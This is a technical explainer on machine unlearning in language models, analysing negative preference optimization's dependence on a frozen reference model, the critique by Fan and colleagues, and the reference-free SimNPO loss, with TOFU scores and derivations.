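# Reference-Model Bias in Negative Preference Optimization and the Reference-Free Variant SimNPO

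## What is negative preference optimization, and why does it compare against the original model?

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a training method that makes a language model forget selected parts of its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* to fix a problem with gradient ascent, an older method that tends to ruin the model while removing the unwanted text. NPO lowers the probability of each unwanted answer and tracks progress by comparing the model with a reference model, a frozen copy made before unlearning began. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Simplicity Prevails* that this comparison directs the effort towards the wrong examples, and they proposed SimNPO, a variant without it. Three of NPO's four authors also co-wrote the second paper.

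### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set, from a trained model. The model should perform as before on the rest of the training data, called the retain set. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, in particular the European "right to be forgotten". If a company has already trained a model on someone's data when they ask for its deletion, erasing the stored copy doesn't change the model. Later work extended unlearning to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

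The obviously correct procedure is to train again from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model is the standard for successful unlearning, but retraining a large language model for every request costs too much. *Position* (2026) notes that other methods can rarely match the retrained model exactly at this scale, so most researchers settle for a model that is approximately indistinguishable from it.

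This standard requires the model to lose only the knowledge that came from training on the forget set, so it can still get some of that set right. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a shape classifier whose forget set holds two circles and a star. A model that never trained on these examples will still recognize the two circles, because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it may well fail on the star. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the harder job of removing a whole topic or behavior of which the forget set is only a sample. NPO aims at untraining, since its stated goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set.

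### TOFU and its scores

Nobody can say how close an unlearned model has come to the retrained one without having the retrained one at hand. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, solved this with invented people. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all, so that no trace of these authors could exist in any model's earlier training. They then fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors, and the task is to make it forget some of them: 2, 10 or 20 authors, known as Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10 after the percentage of the data. The retrained model is now cheap, since it is the same base model fine-tuned on the other authors only. (Maini and colleagues call it the "reference model", which invites confusion, because in the NPO literature that phrase means the frozen original.)

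The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question it divides the probability of wrong answers by the probability of a right one:

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponent converts each answer's probability to a per-token value, so that long and short answers can be compared. For example, one question asks what genre the author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrased right answer gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer uses the same wording but replaces historical fiction with romance. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. A low ratio means the model still favors the right answer.

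Forget quality (FQ) compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained model. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high value means the test does not detect a difference between the models, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a Llama-2-7B model trained on all the authors with one trained without the 20 to be forgotten. That result does not show how well FQ ranks two good methods, but *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still selects its configurations by combining FQ with model utility.

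Model utility (MU) measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should still have. It is the harmonic mean of nine results, which come from applying three measures (the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's own answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio) to three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Because the mean is harmonic, a very low result on any one of the nine pulls the whole score towards zero. In practice, even good scores are well below 1. In Fan and colleagues' Forget05 runs on a Llama-2 chat model, the original and the retrained model both scored 0.62.

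### Why gradient ascent collapses

Most unlearning methods for language models, NPO included, minimize a sum of two terms:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the whole answer y after the prompt x. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss, −log π_θ(y|x), averaged over the retain set, and the retain coefficient λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

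Gradient ascent (GA) flips the sign of the ordinary training loss. Its forget loss is log π_θ(y|x), and minimizing it makes the unwanted answer less and less likely. The reasoning is that training raised the probability of these answers, so lowering it should undo the training. GradDiff (gradient difference) is GA with the retain loss added.

But log π has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does reducing it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹, although in practice the model would never produce an answer with either of those last two probabilities. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the two ways a model can keep lowering this loss: reducing the right token's score, or raising other tokens' scores until the right token's probability is close to zero.

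The gradient makes things worse because GA pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is close to zero while the model is sure of the token and close to 1 once the token has become unlikely. In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) proved for a plain feedforward network that, as the loss goes to infinity, either the weights of the last layer or the gradients on the weights grow without limit. They also observed excessive weight growth in practice under GradDiff, so the retain term does not prevent it.

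Zhang and colleagues named the result catastrophic collapse. Utility drops to zero, forget quality rises for a few steps and then falls, and the text turns into gibberish. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues found that GA ended with a model utility of 0.00 and a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. GradDiff kept a utility of 0.56 but did no better on forget quality. GA's average truth ratio on the forget set was 0.66, the same as the retrained model's, but the test still separated the two models with near certainty because the individual values were spread differently.

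Gradient ascent's unbounded loss may not be its only problem. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes failures of ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain data. Because of this dependence, which a better forget loss would not remove, no method can change the model's behavior on one set without affecting the other.

### From DPO to NPO

NPO's loss comes from work on training chat models on human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred, y_w, and one that they rejected, y_l. The usual approach at the time was to fit a reward function r to these judgments, then train the model for high reward minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is the model before preference training. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of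 text on which the reward function is accurate and stops it from narrowing down to a few high-scoring answers.

The best model under that penalty has a known form, proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

So the reward of an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt, the amount by which the model has raised that answer's log-probability above the reference. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of the two rewards. The constant then cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward function, known as direct preference optimization (DPO):

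DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In unlearning there is no preferred answer, only an unwanted one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated each forget example as a rejected response and deleted the y_w term. With a scaling factor of 2/β in front, this gives the NPO loss:

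NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] ) = (2/β) log( 1 + [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^β )

averaged over the forget set. Deleting the term amounts to comparing the unwanted answer with an imaginary preferred one whose probability never moves. The cancellation that justified DPO needs two real answers, so NPO takes over DPO's formula more than its derivation, and it has to earn its place by how it behaves.

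NPO improves on GA because its loss has a lower bound. The quantity inside the last logarithm is never less than 1, so the loss is never below zero, and it approaches zero as π_θ(y|x) does. Without the added 1, the loss would be 2 log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is the GA loss apart from a factor and a constant.

### The smoothing weight

Each step of training follows the gradient of the loss, and NPO's gradient has a simple form. Since the reference model is frozen, only π_θ changes, and the chain rule gives

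gradient of NPO loss = W × gradient of log π_θ(y|x)

where the second factor is exactly the gradient-ascent step. The smoothing weight is

W = 2σ( β × [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] )

The bracket is the change in the answer's log-probability since unlearning began, which becomes negative as the model forgets. If the log-probability has fallen by d, then W = 2 / (1 + e^(βd)). At the start, d is 0 and W is 1, so the first step of NPO is a plain GA step. As d grows, W shrinks towards zero and the example gradually stops affecting training.

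The parameter β sets how fast the weight falls. With β = 0.1, a fall of 10 in log-probability brings the weight down to 0.54, and a fall of 50 brings it to 0.01. With β = 0.5, a fall of 10 is enough to bring it to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO's gradient approaches GA's as β goes to zero. They call this the "high-temperature limit" because they treat β as an inverse temperature.

In DPO, the reference model anchors a penalty for moving away from it. NPO is meant to move the model away, and it uses the frozen copy as a baseline for measuring how far each answer's probability has fallen, and so when to ease off. Because the weight depends only on this relative drop, two answers whose probabilities have fallen by the same factor get the same weight, even if one was nearly certain at the start and the other very unlikely. Fan and colleagues' criticism of NPO starts from this property.

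### What the 2024 paper proved and found

Zhang and colleagues analyzed the speed of divergence in a simple case, logistic regression with two classes and nearly unrelated inputs. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO slows down because its weight on each example shrinks roughly like e^(−βd), so d can grow only like (1/β) log(1 + ct) after t steps, for some constant c. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3/β to d, whereas it takes GA ten times as far. NPO still never stops diverging, and no theorem in the paper covers a transformer.

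The experiments on TOFU supported the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues ran each method on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs with five random seeds, and reported each at the epoch of its best forget quality. On Forget05, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05, and on Forget10, only NPO with the retain loss did so while keeping most of its utility. On Forget01, GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply, so anyone using GA would have to know when to stop, whereas NPO's plateaued. With the retain loss, NPO answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent, correctly structured sentences that contained wrong facts, and with λ raised to 5, it passed 0.05 even when forgetting half of the authors.

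The retain coefficient affected forgetting as well as utility. On Forget10, forget quality improved when the coefficient rose from 0 to 2, then declined when it rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while the NPO term removes the facts.

Later comparisons were less favorable to NPO. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tuned each method's settings, then blended each unlearned model with the original until performance on other data was about equal. They measured forgetting by extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only a short opening of an answer to complete the rest word for word. On Llama-2-7B with 10% of TOFU to forget, GradDiff reduced the score from 0.83 to 0.10, while NPO reduced it only to 0.37. At 5%, NPO did better, scoring 0.11 against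 GradDiff's 0.34. On paraphrased answers the two were close throughout. Wang and colleagues concluded that GA without a retain loss forgets too much, that NPO often forgets too little, and that a well-tuned GradDiff is still competitive.

The shrinking weight may be part of the reason. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that once NPO's push on a token has faded, the retain loss holds the forgotten content at a level above that of the retrained model. They tested 14 methods at three model sizes on TOFU. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the correct token's margin over its most likely alternative (negative when it trails) was higher than in the retrained model. Fine-tuning on 20 forget examples brought back much of what had been lost. SimNPO was among the 14 methods, so removing the reference model does not remove this weakness.

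## What is reference-model bias, and do NPO's own formulas show it?

NPO's smoothing weight depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes NPO weight examples poorly, a flaw they call reference-model bias. Their first criticism, L1, is that NPO weights the forget set without regard to how hard each example is to forget, so it over-forgets easy examples and under-forgets hard ones. Their second, L2, is that the weights are all about 1 at the start, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent and the model loses utility before the weights shrink.

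NPO's formulas support part of this. The weights do start at 1, and they don't depend on how far each answer's probability still has to fall. But strongly and weakly memorized answers start with the same weight, contrary to what Fan and colleagues suppose, and long answers are quicker to forget than short ones only up to a certain length.

### Uneven effort

Two answers of the same length can need very different amounts of unlearning. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues' original model gave the answers in the forget set an average probability of 0.99, and the retrained model gave them 0.15. Suppose these averages hold for every token. To match the retrained model, the log-probability of a memorized 20-token answer has to fall by 20 × ln(0.99/0.15), or about 38. If the original model never learned an answer and already gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.15, the answer's log-probability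 doesn't need to fall at all.

NPO starts both answers with a weight of 1 and lowers each weight as that answer's probability falls. The answer the model had not memorized keeps most of its weight until NPO has pushed it well below the right level. At β = 0.1, the memorized answer's weight is down to 0.045 by the time it reaches the right level. The frozen copy could distinguish the two answers because it gives the memorized one a far higher probability, but NPO uses only the ratio of the current probability to the frozen one. The charge of reference-model bias therefore follows from NPO's formula alone.

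Fan and colleagues support it with two experiments, one on length and one on memorization. For length, they borrow an argument from work on preference training that a reference model may be biased towards long, low-quality text. Long answers should then take less effort to unlearn. They split the 200 answers of Forget05 into a shorter and a longer half and compared NPO's truth ratios with the retrained model's on each. Forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half.

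That difference is smaller than it looks, because forget quality is a p-value. With 100 answers per model in each half, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value of 0.58 corresponds to a largest gap of 0.11 between the two cumulative distributions, and 0.81 corresponds to a gap of 0.09. Fan and colleagues don't give the gaps, but they follow from the test. The largest gaps in the two halves therefore differ by about two answers in a hundred. Both scores are also far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test found no significant difference between NPO and the retrained model on either half. The result points in the direction that Fan and colleagues predicted, but a very small change would reverse it.

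### The split-memorization test

The memorization experiment showed a much larger effect. Fan and colleagues split Forget05 in half and fine-tuned a Llama-2 7B chat model on the retain set plus one half, so the model had memorized that half and had never trained on the other. They then used NPO and SimNPO to unlearn both halves together.

| Score | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
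| FQ, trained half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| FQ, untrained half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

NPO failed completely on the half that the model had memorized, and it lost more utility than SimNPO. Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to the reference model. They argue that strong memorization means a high π_ref, which reduces the smoothing weight on the examples that need more unlearning.

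The weight can be written in a form that makes this easy to check:

W = 2π_θ(y|x)^β / [π_θ(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β]

A high π_ref can't lower the weight W by itself, even though π_ref appears only in the denominator. Unlearning starts from the reference model, so at the first step π_θ equals π_ref for every example, and W is 1 whether π_ref is 0.9 or 10⁻³⁰. The criticism of NPO's early weights rests on this fact. If two answers currently have the same probability, the one with the higher π_ref has the lower weight, but only because its probability has already fallen further.

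When log-probabilities fall at different speeds, NPO gives larger weights to the answers that fall more slowly. Suppose that after some steps the log-probability of an easy answer has fallen by 50 and that of a hard one by 5. At β = 0.1 the easy answer has a weight of 0.013 and the hard one 0.76, more than fifty times as much. So if "hard" means slow to fall, NPO shifts weight towards the hard examples. In Fan and colleagues' own plots, NPO's weights are likewise fairly uniform in the early epochs and begin to reflect the difficulty of each example later on. Their criticism is then that the adjustment comes too late, which is a weaker claim than that NPO ignores difficulty.

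NPO did badly on the memorized half even though its weights started out equal. A likely reason is that the gradient the weight multiplies is close to zero while the model is still sure of a token. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calculates the gradient's total size over the raw scores of all possible tokens as 2(1 − p) for a token with probability p.

Singh and colleagues used this expression to study training towards a refusal such as "No idea". It also holds for memorized tokens, because gradient ascent only reverses the gradient's sign. The gradient's size is 0.02 at a probability of 0.99 and 1.7 at 0.15, which is 85 times as large. In the first steps of the split test, the untrained half would therefore have supplied nearly all of the gradient, even if every weight were 1. Gradient ascent has the same problem even though it has no reference model.

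NPO's weighting is still partly at fault under this explanation. SimNPO multiplies the same gradient by its own weight and still reached 0.70 on both halves, so something in it must make up for the weak gradient on memorized text. Its weight is larger for answers to which the model still assigns high probability, while NPO's weight doesn't compensate in this way at the start. But under this explanation the reference model fails to correct an imbalance that comes from elsewhere, whereas Fan and colleagues argue that it causes the imbalance.

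The scores on the untrained half are also hard to interpret. Before any unlearning, the model scored 0.01 there. Neither it nor a model trained only on the retain set had ever seen those answers, so one would expect the test to show no difference between them. The halves may share authors, in which case training on one would have taught the model something about the other, but Fan and colleagues write only that the halves follow the same distribution. Ordinary variation between two training runs could also explain the score. Either way, the rise from 0.01 to 0.47 under NPO does not measure forgetting of those 100 answers, because the model never trained on them. The difference between NPO's 0.47 and SimNPO's 0.70 again corresponds to two answers in a hundred (largest gaps of 0.12 and 0.10).

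The remaining contrast, 0.00 against 0.70 on the trained half, is large. But a p-value near zero doesn't show whether a model forgot too little or too much. Gradient ascent scores near zero on forget quality because it goes much too far, and the original model does because it has forgotten nothing. Fan and colleagues suggest that NPO under-forgot the trained half, and the gradient sizes make that plausible. Still, the NPO model lost 0.13 of its utility, so it clearly changed a lot, and the score alone doesn't rule out that it overshot. Fan and colleagues also ran a synthetic version of both experiments on Markov chains, where they could set length and memorization directly.

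### Are long answers really faster to forget?

Fan and colleagues back up the length experiment by deriving how many steps NPO needs to forget an answer. They conclude that NPO forgets long answers faster than short ones and so can't forget both to the same extent at the same time. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, starts from the same weight but keeps a term that they approximate away.

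Let an answer have n tokens, and let L be the amount by which the average log-probability per token has fallen, in natural-log units (nats). The answer's total fall is nL, so the weight is 2/(1 + e^(βnL)). Assume that every token has the same gradient and that this gradient stays constant. An answer with n tokens then gets n pushes per step, and NPO multiplies them by the weight:

dL/dt = 2n / (1 + e^(βnL))

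Solving for the time needed to reach a fall of L gives

t = [ (e^(βnL) − 1)/(βn) + L ] / (2n)

in units set by the learning rate and the size of the gradient. There are two opposing effects of length here. More tokens mean more pushes, which is the n in the last denominator. But more tokens also mean a larger total fall for the same fall per token, and the weight shrinks exponentially in the total fall.

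The table shows the result at β = 0.1 for two targets. The first, which Fan and colleagues also use, halves each token's probability (L = 0.693). The second lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.15 (L = 1.887), which is the gap between the original and retrained models on Forget05.

| Tokens | Weight after halving | Time to halve | Time to fall from 0.99 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.152 | 0.50 |
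| 20 | 0.40 | 0.055 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 5.95 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.515 | about 78,000 |

For halving, a 20-token answer is forgotten almost three times as fast as a 5-token one, and a 40-token answer takes about as long as a 20-token one. A 100-token answer takes more than three times as long as a 5-token one. Forgetting is fastest at exactly 2/(βL) tokens, about 29 here, so longer answers are forgotten faster only up to that length.

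The answer length at which NPO forgets fastest depends on β and on the target. Fan and colleagues searched for β between 0.05 and 0.2. The fastest length for halving is 58 tokens at β = 0.05 and 14 at β = 0.2. A stricter target shortens it further. To reach the retrained model's level at β = 0.1, the fastest length is about 11 tokens, and a 40-token answer takes about twelve times as long as a 5-token one. On this account NPO would under-forget long answers, which is the opposite of what Fan and colleagues argue.

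Their derivation reaches a different answer because of its last step. They ignore the reference model, or equivalently set π_ref to about 1, and approximate the weight by 2e^(−βnL). The number of steps needed to bring the average token probability down to ε is then proportional to

[ (1/ε)^(βn) − 1 ] / (βn²)

and they simplify this to log(1/ε)/n, which does fall steadily with length. The simplification is valid only if βn is small. With β = 0.1 and 20 tokens, βn is already 2. Without it, their own expression has the same turn as the one above: at ε = 0.5 it gives 0.166, 0.075, 0.094 and 1.02 for 5, 20, 40 and 100 tokens.

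The formula also leaves out the reference model, so it is an odd basis for finding fault with that model. The weight still depends on length because it is computed from the sum of the log-probabilities over the whole answer, and that sum grows in magnitude with the number of tokens.

These times are not forecasts of training steps, because the gradient on a token is not constant. By Singh and colleagues' expression, it grows from 0.02 to 1.7 as the token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.15. The answers also share the model's parameters, so training on one lowers the probability of others, and an answer's probability can keep falling after its weight has gone to zero. The 78,000 in the last row mostly means that NPO on its own would in practice never push a 100-token answer that far at this β. But Fan and colleagues' derivation makes a very similar assumption about the gradient, so it can't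 explain any better than the table why the longer half of Forget05 scored higher. Their printed example answers are a sentence or two long, and in that range the table shows that greater length has little effect on halving and hinders reaching the retrained level. If the difference between 0.58 and 0.81 is real, it probably has some other cause.

### Does NPO begin as gradient ascent?

The criticism of NPO's early weights is true at the first step by construction. Fan and colleagues plotted each example's weight during the first epoch (one pass through the forget set) against the length of the answer. The weights varied widely, but most were close to 1. They also measured forget quality and utility at each epoch, and found that utility dropped more in the early epochs with NPO than with SimNPO. They conclude that NPO behaves like gradient ascent early on and may greatly reduce utility even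 if the weights shrink later.

At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.9 after an answer's log-probability has fallen by 2, and it reaches 0.5 after a fall of 11. In a 20-token answer, a fall of 11 lowers the average token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.57. That is a substantial drop, but 0.57 is still far above the retrained model's 0.15, so the weight slows unlearning well before the answer gets close to the target.

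In all their experiments, Fan and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from a low value over the first epoch and lowered it afterwards. Weights near 1 in that epoch therefore partly reflect that the model has hardly changed yet. The first steps, when NPO is closest to gradient ascent, are also the smallest of that epoch, which limits the harm they can do.

There is also evidence that early gradient ascent isn't especially harmful. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each training step with a dot product of two gradients, one from the unlearning objective and one from the model's ordinary loss on a given set of data. A negative value means the step makes the model worse on that data, which is desirable only for the forget set. They ran gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU with Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps, or five epochs. Before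 roughly the twentieth step, the gain in unlearning could exceed the damage to other knowledge. The severe damage came between steps 20 and 40.

The timing fits how gradient ascent fails, which is by putting the most emphasis on what the model has already forgotten. Wang and colleagues measured that emphasis as the factor 1/p, which passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30. NPO's weight is meant to cancel this emphasis, so it needs to be small late in training, when the probabilities are tiny. A dozen or so early steps at a weight near 1 would fall in the period when gradient ascent did comparatively little harm. Those steps may still do harm, since Fan and colleagues observed an early drop in utility, but the timing makes NPO's initial similarity to gradient ascent a less serious problem than it sounds.

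NPO and SimNPO are also hard to compare because their retain losses have different strengths relative to their forget steps. Fan and colleagues searched for the retain coefficient λ between 0.5 and 1.5 for NPO and between 0.05 and 0.25 for SimNPO. SimNPO also divides each example's forget step by the length of the answer, so for a 30-token answer that step starts out about thirty times smaller. At the middle of each range, the retain loss is therefore about 4.5 times as strong relative to the forget step in SimNPO as in NPO. That alone could explain SimNPO's gentler start. Showing that the reference model caused the difference would require comparing the methods at the same balance between forgetting and retaining, or at the same amount of forgetting.

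### After the first epoch

The effect of the weights after they shrink may matter more than their starting values. Wang and colleagues, whose calibrated comparison found that a well-tuned GradDiff could compete with NPO, tracked NPO's average weight while unlearning 5% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B. The weight fell quickly to 0 shortly after the end of the first epoch, and the loss and extraction strength barely changed after that. They conclude that the weight acts as early stopping, which protects the model but can leave the unlearning incomplete.

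Fan and colleagues describe the same curve, but they object that the weights are too high in the first epoch, while Wang and colleagues worry that they are too low later. If the weights reach zero soon after the first epoch, NPO has only a short period in which to do most of its unlearning, and an answer is likely to keep whatever probability it still has by then. The length of the period depends on β. Wang and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 after tuning. At that value, an answer loses half of its weight once its log-probability has fallen by only 2.2. Fan and colleagues used smaller values, which keep the weights high for longer, and trained NPO for up to 20 epochs on Forget05 to get its best result, compared with 10 for SimNPO.

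Wang and colleagues analysed NPO's gradients using the model at steps 5, 10 and 15 of training. They sorted the forget examples by weight and estimated how much a plain gradient-ascent step on each one would damage other knowledge and how much it would contribute to forgetting. NPO tended to give large weights to examples whose steps did little damage. So the weight not only ends training early but also steers the remaining updates towards examples that are safe to unlearn. This selectivity weakens the charge that NPO ignores difficulty, which would have more support if the early stop treated every example alike.

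However, safe examples are not necessarily the ones that need the most unlearning. The examples with large weights also tended to contribute less to forgetting, which weakened NPO's unlearning overall. Some examples that would have contributed a great deal, with almost no damage to other knowledge, still received small weights. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite error among examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, where steps that did serious damage received fairly large weights.

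## How does SimNPO work?

NPO's loss depends on how much an answer's log-probability has changed relative to a frozen copy of the original model. SimNPO keeps the form of this loss but replaces that change with the current model's average log-probability per token, so it doesn't need the frozen copy. An answer gets a large weight while this average is high and a small weight once it falls, whatever the answer's initial probability.

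### Why not just delete the reference model?

NPO's smoothing weight is

W = 2π_θ(y|x)^β / [π_θ(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β]

Setting π_ref to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but the remaining terms in W then cancel, leaving W = 2 however much the model has forgotten. This constant weight turns the method back into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues give the constant as 1, but any constant leads to the same problem. The loss also loses its lower bound, because the ratio π_θ/π_ref grows so large that the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible.

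Setting π_ref to 1 works better, since the weight becomes 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + 1), which shrinks as the model forgets. But this weight still depends on the answer's length. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer has a low probability even if each token is likely. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.1, or a token probability of about 0.90. At β = 0.1, a 5-token answer then has a weight of 0.975 and a 100-token answer a weight of 0.54, although their tokens are equally likely on average. SimNPO avoids this by averaging the token log-probabilities instead of summing them.

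### What SimPO contributes

The averaging comes from preference training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed *SimPO*, a version of DPO without a reference model, because they saw two drawbacks in DPO's log-ratio reward. It requires running a second model during training, and it differs from the average log-probability, which better describes what the model tends to generate. When they trained with DPO, almost half of the training pairs that the reward ranked correctly were ranked in the opposite order by average log-probability.

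SimPO uses the average itself as the reward:

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. A plain sum would penalize length, because every extra token lowers it. If the preferred answer were the longer one, training would have to inflate the probability of long text to rank it higher. Meng and colleagues also added a margin γ, by which the preferred answer's reward must exceed the rejected one's:

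SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Both the division by length and γ helped. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare chat answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. On this benchmark, a 7B Mistral model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. It won 11.9% without the division by length and 16.8% with γ = 0. Training with DPO instead gave 15.1%.

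### The loss and its gradient

Write n for the number of tokens in an answer and m for its mean log-probability, so m = log π_θ(y|x) / n. It is 0 when the model is certain of every token and becomes more negative as the model becomes less sure. Fan and colleagues made the same changes to SimPO's loss that turn DPO's into NPO's, dropping the preferred answer and multiplying by 2/β:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ( −βm − γ ) = (2/β) log( 1 + e^(βm + γ) )

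averaged over the forget set. The loss is never below zero, and it approaches zero as m goes to minus infinity.

The gradient takes two steps. Differentiating the loss with respect to m gives

(2/β) × β e^(βm + γ) / (1 + e^(βm + γ)) = 2σ(βm + γ)

Since m is log π_θ(y|x) divided by n, its own gradient is the gradient-ascent step divided by n. Multiplying the two gives

gradient of SimNPO loss = [ 2σ(βm + γ) / n ] × gradient of log π_θ(y|x)

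The bracket is SimNPO's smoothing weight. Fan and colleagues note that it stays below 2/n, which is true for any margin. With their default of γ = 0, the weight never exceeds 1/n, because a log-probability can't be positive, so βm is at most 0 and σ(βm) is at most 1/2.

### An example

The table compares three answers with different mean log-probabilities at the start of unlearning, using β = 2.5 and γ = 0 for SimNPO. It shows the weights before division by answer length. The last two columns show each weight multiplied by 2(1 − p), the size of the gradient with respect to a token's raw scores, assuming every token in an answer has the same probability p.

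| Mean log-probability | Token probability p | SimNPO weight × n | NPO weight | SimNPO push | NPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.152 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 1 | 0.023 | 1.73 |

NPO weights all three answers equally because none has changed yet, while SimNPO gives the memorized answer about 73 times the weight of the least certain one. Memorized tokens have very small gradients, so in the last two columns the least certain answer gets about 44 times the push of the memorized one under NPO, while under SimNPO the memorized answer gets somewhat more than the least certain one. SimNPO's weight removes most of the imbalance, but the push is still not proportional to memorization, since the answer in the middle gets the most.

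The same rule applies later in training. Suppose one 20-token answer has fallen from a mean log-probability of −0.02 to −1, while another of the same length has been at −1 from the start. SimNPO gives both the same weight because it uses only the current value. NPO at β = 0.1 gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1.

On TOFU, this dependence on confidence has little effect at first. The original model gives the Forget05 answers an average probability of 0.99, so 2σ(βm) is about 0.99 for a typical answer. Nearly all the initial variation in SimNPO's weights therefore comes from dividing by length. Differences in confidence matter only after the probabilities of some answers have fallen further than those of others.

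Facts learned in pretraining start from much lower probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured the average log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives to the tokens of correct answers. It was −0.52 for questions about four celebrities and −1.78 for questions about obscure historical events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. At β = 2.5, answers at these averages start with weights of 0.43 and 0.023 before division by length. SimNPO would therefore barely lower the probability of the obscure answers, although the model could answer about three quarters of those questions in at least one phrasing. A smaller β would help, but the weight would still depend on the probability of a particular wording, and a model can know a fact without being sure of the wording.

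Division by length also changes how long forgetting takes. If the average log-probability per token has fallen by L from near zero, and each token's gradient stays constant, SimNPO's rate of forgetting is

dL/dt = 2 / (1 + e^(βL))

Under the same assumptions, NPO has the answer length n in both the numerator and the exponent. In SimNPO, n drops out, so short and long answers reach a given level after the same number of steps. Fan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a similar argument. This conclusion depends on the constant gradient, which is unrealistic for memorized text, but SimNPO removes the direct effect of length on the weight.

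### β, γ and λ

The temperature β sets how quickly the weight falls as the model assigns lower probability to the response. Fan and colleagues searched values of β from 1.5 to 5.5 on TOFU. At a mean log-probability of −1, the weight before division by length is 0.36 for β = 1.5 and 0.008 for β = 5.5.

| Data to forget | β for SimNPO | λ for SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% of authors | 1.5–3.5 | 0.05–0.25 |
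| TOFU, 10% of authors | 2.5–5.5 | 0.05–0.25 |
| News articles and Harry Potter books | 0.5–1.0 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Biosecurity texts | 0.05–7.5 | 5 |

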